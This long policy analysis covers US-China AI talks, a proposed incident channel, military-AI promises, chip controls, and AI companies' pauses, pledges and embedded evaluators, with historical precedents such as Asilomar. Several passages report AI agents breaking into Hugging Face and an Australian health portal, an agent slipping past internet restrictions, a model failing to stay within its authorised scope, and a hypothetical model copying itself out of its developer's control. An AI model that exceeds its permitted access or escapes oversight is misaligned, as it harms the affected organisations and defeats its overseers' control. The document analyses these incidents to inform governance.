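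| Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, on "risks and benefits related to SI" | China-US AI Dialogue, on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

Apart from the name, the two accounts are almost identical. This is an improvement on May, when only one government announced a dialogue. The difference in name seems to be branding, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. The name could still cause trouble if it were used to decide which incidents count, because many researchers use the word only for systems that do not exist yet.

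The accounts give almost no detail on how the channel would work. Berkowitz says it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. The governments also did not announce when the channel would open.

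Responsibility for the dialogue was also unclear. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred him to "the competent authorities" without naming them, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In practice, Bessent and He have been in charge. They already had a working forum and regular contact, so they could start quickly. But with them in charge, a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now delay talks on AI safety.

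### How a warning would travel

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the American government broadcaster VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Without a federal law requiring such reports, American officials might not know about an incident in time to warn anyone.

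Experts disagree on where the threshold should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. OpenAI's agents also breached a health data portal run by the Australian government, and a US-China channel would not have warned Australia.

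The government receiving a warning also has to believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A warning sent before the victim noticed anything would be more convincing, because a real attacker would want to avoid detection. But an early warning would also reveal more to a rival about what the country's AI systems can do and how they escaped control. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

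Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of either should reach both leaders quickly if it affects the systems that control nuclear weapons. A technical office could handle most other cases, so the channel may need more than one level.

The delay by early December, about ten weeks after the Washington summit, was not unusual in itself. The 1963 hotline also took about ten weeks to start working after the American and Soviet governments agreed to it. But the 1963 agreement specified the cables and equipment, whereas the September texts do not even name an office. The American and Chinese armed forces are having trouble with similar details. They held talks on crisis communication and unsafe encounters in November, but their work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had been slow, partly because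 American officials disagreed with one another, according to The Korea Times.

### Whether the summer's incidents caused the shift

The dates do not support treating the dialogue as a whole as a response to the incidents earlier that summer, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start a dialogue, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). By 21 July, five people had told Reuters about plans for talks in September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had concluded only the day before that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so the two governments can hardly have planned the talks in response to that.

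The incidents may have contributed more to the channel. Bessent focused on it in New York in September, when the agents' behaviour was public knowledge, and both Triolo and LaRoche use OpenAI's agents to explain why a channel is needed. But Bessent gave more general reasons. Before the New York meeting, he said the United States was still the leader in AI and was willing to discuss how to avoid shared risks, according to ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. In November, he said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

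Observers give opposite explanations for the American interest in talks. Chan thinks Trump feels freer to approve them because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chinese commentators said in July that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). Those partnerships came two months after the May summit, so they cannot explain the original decision.

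The case that events at home changed Trump's mind may be stronger for later in the year. In September he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in the meantime a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that in the midterm elections voters of both parties had shown opposition to unchecked data centre construction. This doesn't prove what moved him, but the most plausible account is that the governments had already arranged to talk, the incidents made a channel an obvious thing to agree on, and Xi's visit set the date.

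### Shenzhen and an unwritten promise

On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides planned to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Letting drones choose their own targets would break the broader rule, but it could satisfy the narrower one if a general had approved the operation.

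According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the promise. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)), but the account does not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. Bessent's promise covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that both sides made it. The governments also have not explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

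A clear text would be useful even if nobody could check compliance, because it would at least give officers written rules to train on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an enemy does. He thinks that without defined limits, commanders on either side could come to depend on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

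Trump's joint guardrails are even vaguer, since he gave no details of what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

It is doubtful that the promised November round of the dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as the 27th. It also said the two sides had agreed only to meet before the end of the year, a looser deadline than the one in either government's account. Bessent and He do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. In early December, the South China Morning Post described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear, according to The Free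 Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If officials met on the 27th, neither government appears to have announced a result.

### Chip controls in the week of the summit

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. American rules already stopped these companies from buying the best chips, but they could still rent computing power from foreign data centres that had them. The new rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, although the Chinese account of the summit did not mention chips.

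The timing also had a domestic cause, because the administration was under pressure to close loopholes.

The United States could offer to sell China more chips in exchange for limits on dangerous AI development, but it does not seem to have tried. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling it none. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent reports few orders for it because Chinese companies are trying to build their own, so more H200s would be a weak inducement. Better chips might interest China more, but selling them would help it catch up, which the controls are meant to prevent.

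Like the chip embargo in the ten-actor example, the controls also put less pressure on China over time, because they push it to rely less on foreign suppliers. Trump conceded that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would have more chipmakers to track.

The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. At the APEC summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said people had to watch AI carefully. China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Guardrails that Trump negotiates with Xi would be largely consistent with his position, because they would not be global. But the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries shortly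 before the summit, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning against "closed and exclusive small circles", as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports. An agreement between the two countries might avoid both disputes, but it would exclude every other country.

### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, that belief can lead the follower to keep racing even when the leader would prefer to pause. McGuire still sees some value in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for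 the foreseeable future".

Some analysts of the Shenzhen summit are more suspicious of the two governments' motives. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an Asia-Pacific institute in Taiwan, says China's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". On this view, the dialogue is a way to delay American pressure, and the number of meetings is a poor measure of progress. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent has openly said much the same.

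Sisson sees more room for progress. She did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she thinks later agreements could build on even a modest one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start by having the two countries discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such a discussion would not require either government to trust the other. It could also help reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins, which made players stop cooperating in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

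In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would have been a start on this.

Chinese experts might accept some limits of this kind, though not a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". But he also said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Many American advocates of restraint worry about the same systems. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, urged the two governments to put the incident channel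 into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

So far the record fits McGuire's view better than Sisson's, because the governments have added only spoken promises to what they agreed in September. But ten weeks is a short time to judge a foundation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times. If they defined an incident in writing, or named the offices that would send and receive the warnings, McGuire's limit would look too low.

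## How restraint spreads and unravels among AI companies and researchers

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with almost the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. The United States and China, by contrast, had needed almost three years of occasional meetings to agree on an incident channel. Companies and small groups of experts can move faster because a few people make the decision and no parliament has to ratify it. Those same people can reverse it, as happened at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company dropped its best-known safety pledge.

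### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

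As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines based on this plan in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

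The moratorium was easier to maintain because only a few laboratories had mastered the technique and the pause was narrow and likely to be short. Scientists also do experiments largely to publish them, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the result and lose most of the benefit. Once the guidelines were in place, the NIH could withdraw money from laboratories that ignored them.

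Commercial interest soon made restraint harder. Investors and scientists founded Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, two months before the guidelines appeared, and the guidelines did not bind privately funded research. In early 1977, a university team in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Meanwhile, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, but many biologists lobbied against them and none passed. The feared accidents had not occurred by 1979, when the NIH began to relax its rules.

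Asilomar also did not influence secret military work. Soviet biologists attended, but their government went on expanding its biological weapons programme. Berg later argued that scientists should agree on safeguards before companies dominate a field, because afterwards it is too late.

### Mirror life, before anyone has much to lose

A more recent warning came much earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose proteins and DNA would be mirror images of those in existing life. Immune systems and natural predators recognise molecules by their shape, so mirror bacteria might evade them and could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away, but they asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for attempts.

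Some of the signatories gave up their own projects. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, stopped her US government-funded work towards a mirror cell. Scientists and funders discussed the risk at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium. No funder is publicly known to have backed an attempt to build a mirror organism since the warning.

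The warning therefore changed behaviour quickly, but it met little opposition. Almost nobody was close to making mirror bacteria in 2024, and no company depended on them for its income. By contrast, Berg's group in 1974 was asking laboratories to stop experiments they could have done that month. The harder dispute is about research that could lead to a mirror cell. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would help to produce them but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Chemists who work on such molecules do not want a ban on the organism to extend to their research.

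AI companies are in the opposite position, because the systems they would have to hold back are their main products.

### A pledge that depended on the competition

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety policies before the Paris summit the following February. Each company would set the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. The promise to hold back a model is much harder to check, since each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it.

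Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023 to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

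The ten-actor example follows the same reasoning, and if every developer accepts it, nobody stops. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If all developers adopted that condition, at most one would pause, and none would in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

A conditional commitment is normally a promise to act if others do. Anthropic's version releases the company from its promise if others do not act. That is easier for its investors to accept, but it gives competitors no reason to join, because Anthropic offers them nothing in return.

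Four months later, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It suggested nuclear arms control as a loose model and wanted the leading developers to take part and prove that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. The call is at least consistent with the change in February, since a company that thinks restraint is useless alone has good reason to want it from everyone. But it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until the others agree.

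### How the open letters moved inside the companies

No leading developer stopped in response to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. A 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Most signatories of each document worked outside the companies they hoped to restrain.

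Employees of the AI companies themselves signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. They asked the American government to support international work on technology and rules for controlling the pace of the most advanced AI development. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they wrote, according to the text reproduced by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

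The request was much milder than those of 2023 and 2025. The Decoder points out that the letter asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagreed about much else. This probably made it easier for executives to sign, but it also makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many employees wanted to slow down at the time.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by the time the programmer Willison wrote about the letter. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers hid their names even though senior executives had signed. Some may have disliked publicity, but Kuran's theory would also predict this if supporting a slowdown still seemed risky for a career.

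The letter was a form of staff pressure, but companies also backed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. A company that wants its rivals to slow down has reason to promote such a letter, and a letter that asks the government to act leaves the company free to continue in the meantime.

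Researchers can also influence companies through their choice of employer. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he makes use of this competition. When a new employee has chosen Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The evidence is also only Amodei's own account, and he does not name a practice that spread this way.

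### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave competitors something specific to match. It set out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its training methods and models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else.

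There is a good argument for evaluators to start work inside the companies. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could also confirm whether a company had slowed down, which rivals would need to know before slowing down themselves. Apollo stands to gain work from such arrangements, but its argument about timing does not depend on that.

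The two companies then carried out the first step in different ways. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two firms already had a joint business group, although several evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other major business with the company they assess. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

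OpenAI's pledge took about nine weeks to produce signed contracts. In October, the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, and embedded evaluators learn little from staff who are afraid to talk to them.

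On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of late September, a weaker commitment, and did not mention Altman's pledge. In a later commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about both companies and attributes the limits partly to their need to protect intellectual property.

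Altman could match Amodei's promise in a day because promises are public and require little at first. Giving evaluators access is more demanding, and it is much harder for competitors to see how much access each company gives, so companies may match each other's announcements but not the access they provide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

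### Pauses that stopped different things

Companies also paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

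The incidents seem a more likely main cause of these pauses than the staff letter, although Fortune reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter. By 30 July, two days after the letter appeared, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The letter may have made the later pauses easier to defend to colleagues and investors.

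The August pauses overlapped, but there is no sign that the companies agreed on them. They stopped different activities for different periods, and each decided alone when to resume. A joint pause would protect each company from losing ground to the other. Without one, each could limit its losses only by keeping its pause short or narrow, and both did. Fortune describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

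In late September, OpenAI went further after one of its agents slipped past internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI itself would decide when to resume training, once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

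Companies can hold back a release without slowing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does less to prevent a loss of control during development, and the company can still use the model to build the next one.

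### Meta's objection and the White House accord

In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His view is that each company can decide for itself when to wait. This would work if a company bore all the harm from a bad decision, but most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on others. Zuckerberg also disagreed, at least in emphasis, with Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, who had signed the staff letter.

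Two weeks later, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The agreement is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets out four layers of oversight within each company but does not limit the pace of development, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his position. Fewer leaders would probably have signed an agreement that did limit the pace.

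The government and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
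| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Nine weeks after the signing, the companies had mostly turned general promises into deadlines, all still to come. The deadlines are useful because outsiders can check in February whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), and each company sets its own standards for internal controls.

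The accord's modest terms may also have weakened the stronger pledges made before it. In September, OpenAI was expected to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. By November, it could point to an agreement with the president that required only an external auditor. If companies can choose which promise to match, matching can lower commitments as well as raise them.

### Money, newcomers and models that nobody can recall

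The companies that call for restraint also need a lot of money. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had filed a draft for a possible share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Investors in such companies expect rapid growth. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A long slowdown would therefore also hurt many people outside the industry, and politicians would face pressure to end it.

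A deal is easier to reach when there are few leading developers, but it also makes entry more attractive. If the leaders slow down, a company behind them needs less money and time to catch up. The Seoul commitments included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, but the White House accord covers only American companies. American developers fear that if they slow down alone, China will take the lead.

Open-weight models cause a more lasting problem. A company can stop selling access to a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights, it cannot get the copies back or make people keep the safeguards. If such a model has a dangerous ability, a pause by other developers will not remove it. According to Axios, Chinese open-weight models were close behind the best American ones in July 2026. They also weaken commercial restraint, since customers who lose access to a withheld model may find a free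 one that is nearly as good.

The companies disagree on how to respond to this. Days before the staff letter, others in the industry published a letter supporting open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, and Amodei called for action against rivals who train their models on the output of better ones. Developers that give away their models might reasonably suspect that safety rules written by Anthropic would favour companies that sell access to theirs.

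### When competitors may not agree

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A good purpose is usually no defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The law is strict for good reason, since rivals can also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution-control devices.

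*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, calls for a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities to pause and notify its competitors, who would then pause related work until they understood the danger. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But competitors that agreed in advance to stop together could be sued under competition law, which the proposal identifies as a major obstacle.

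Companies that announce pledges separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with evaluators, run less legal risk because each decides for itself. That helps explain why public offers and replies have spread further than joint limits on pace. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to pace development together and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But neither state legislators' encouragement nor a president's approval exempts an agreement from federal law. Congress could pass an exemption, preferably a narrow one that required a public body to approve each agreement.

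Congress could also impose the limits itself, so that companies would not need to agree on them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Unlike the voluntary pledges, such a law would apply to new American companies and could carry penalties. It would not bind foreign developers.

### What the company policies leave out

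Company safety policies mostly aim to prevent disasters. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they contain little about how developers would respond together if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have internal thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, but the companies have no common vocabulary for incidents that involve several kinds of risk and no agreed procedure for escalating them. None of the companies knows what the others would do once their own thresholds were crossed.

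One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. The escape would not be obviously catastrophic, and each company involved might follow its own policy. The developer might shut down related systems, while a cloud provider kept hosting the copy because nobody had told it what to look for, and a rival kept training a similar model.

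He proposes a register run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised, or receive lighter regulation for a good plan. The simplest version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises.

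The register could make pauses less risky for the companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI each knew beforehand that the other would stop a certain kind of training after a serious escape, both would have less reason to fear losing ground. They would not need to agree on a common plan, though competition authorities might still object if their separate plans amounted to a coordinated limit on production. Mengesha thinks a register could start in one country or among a few companies and connect with others later.

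However, he seems to misread Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, which he cites to argue that cooperation collapses because people are unsure how others will respond. The students in those experiments had pledged to each other beforehand how much they would contribute, and cooperation still failed because nobody knew where the danger began. Knowing a rival's plans helps a company only if it is willing to pause when others do.

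Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger limits what managers can do later and shows competitors when the company is likely to stop. Mengesha concedes that some companies would file impressive plans without the ability or intention to carry them out, and that officials might mistake complete paperwork for real preparation. Exercises could expose some of these problems if the authority chose the scenario and companies had to respond without rehearsing. The bonds would be a stronger test, but companies that have so far accepted only voluntary commitments are unlikely to agree to a financial penalty.

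## How well past episodes predict the speed of AI coordination

Governments have made very few binding agreements on AI, so predictions about how fast one could come rest mostly on precedents from other technologies and crises. People who study these precedents disagree. Some expect governments to agree quickly once their leaders take the risk seriously. Others expect little progress before a disaster, or think competition will keep blocking agreement even after one.

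### Three predictions and what would count against them

Jedlička expects attitudes to AI to shift as abruptly as in a bank run, and Martin and Kelly think restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. A quick agreement would require each leader to believe that a catastrophe would do far more harm than winning would do good, and that the rival's leader believes this too. The leaders may not need to fear the same thing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers worry mainly about AI escaping human control, but they point out that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people with other worries might support one.

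Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments to accept. They think better summits will not help because the obstacles are rivalry, secretive companies, weak institutions and falling trust in the media, governments and scientists. They expect a crisis to overcome these obstacles by forcing quick decisions. That is plausible for the first three obstacles, but a crisis does not obviously restore trust, and COVID-19 seems to have damaged it.

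Dasdan's five-condition argument is the most formal version of the view that the structure of the competition blocks agreement. AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews AI's effects on society, reached a similar conclusion in its first report in five years, published on 10 November 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the report called the results of AI summits fragmentary and without legal force, criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and was pessimistic about whether they would keep to any rules.

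| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fast, once leaders take the risk seriously | Both presidents say they fear a catastrophe and would stop if the other did, but two years later they have agreed on nothing |
| Only after a crisis | The United States and China accept a binding limit on frontier AI before any AI disaster |
| Blocked by the competition | The two countries accept a verified limit while still close rivals |

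In May 2023, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept racing. Taking the risk seriously was therefore not enough to make them stop. A defender of the first prediction could reply that neither man trusted his competitors to stop. That may be true, but the prediction can't be tested if its defenders can blame every failure on a lack of trust.

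The other two predictions are too strong as general rules. No sudden disaster preceded the Mine Ban Treaty or the Kigali Amendment, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 while each still saw the other as its main enemy. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for such cases by writing "may" and accepting that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas.

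A crisis could also make leaders take the risk seriously. If it did, the outcome would fit both of the first two predictions, and only a long period without a disaster could distinguish them.

### What the famous cases leave out

People remember disasters that led to treaties better than those that didn't. Suppose 100 disasters occurred and ten led to treaties. If historians wrote about all ten successes but only ten of the 90 failures, their readers would think half of all disasters lead to treaties, when only 10% do.

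The choice of cases also limits which claims a study can test. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that differed in their global impact and in the response, which was interventionist for the financial crisis, networked for WannaCry and improvised for COVID-19. That is better than choosing three successes, but all three cases are crises, so comparing them cannot show what happens without one. To test whether agreement needs a crisis, a researcher would have to start with a list of agreements and check whether a crisis preceded each one. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand how far back to look, because almost every treaty follows some disaster if the search goes back far enough.

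Even if every past case fit the same pattern, so few cases would be weak evidence. If a researcher drew six agreements between rival powers at random and all six had followed a crisis, the share of all such agreements reached without one could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Political alignment, one of the five conditions in the earlier comparison of disasters, is also easy to define to fit an outcome that is already known. Medical researchers guard against this by publishing their planned comparisons before they know the results, and one team studying treaties has done the same.

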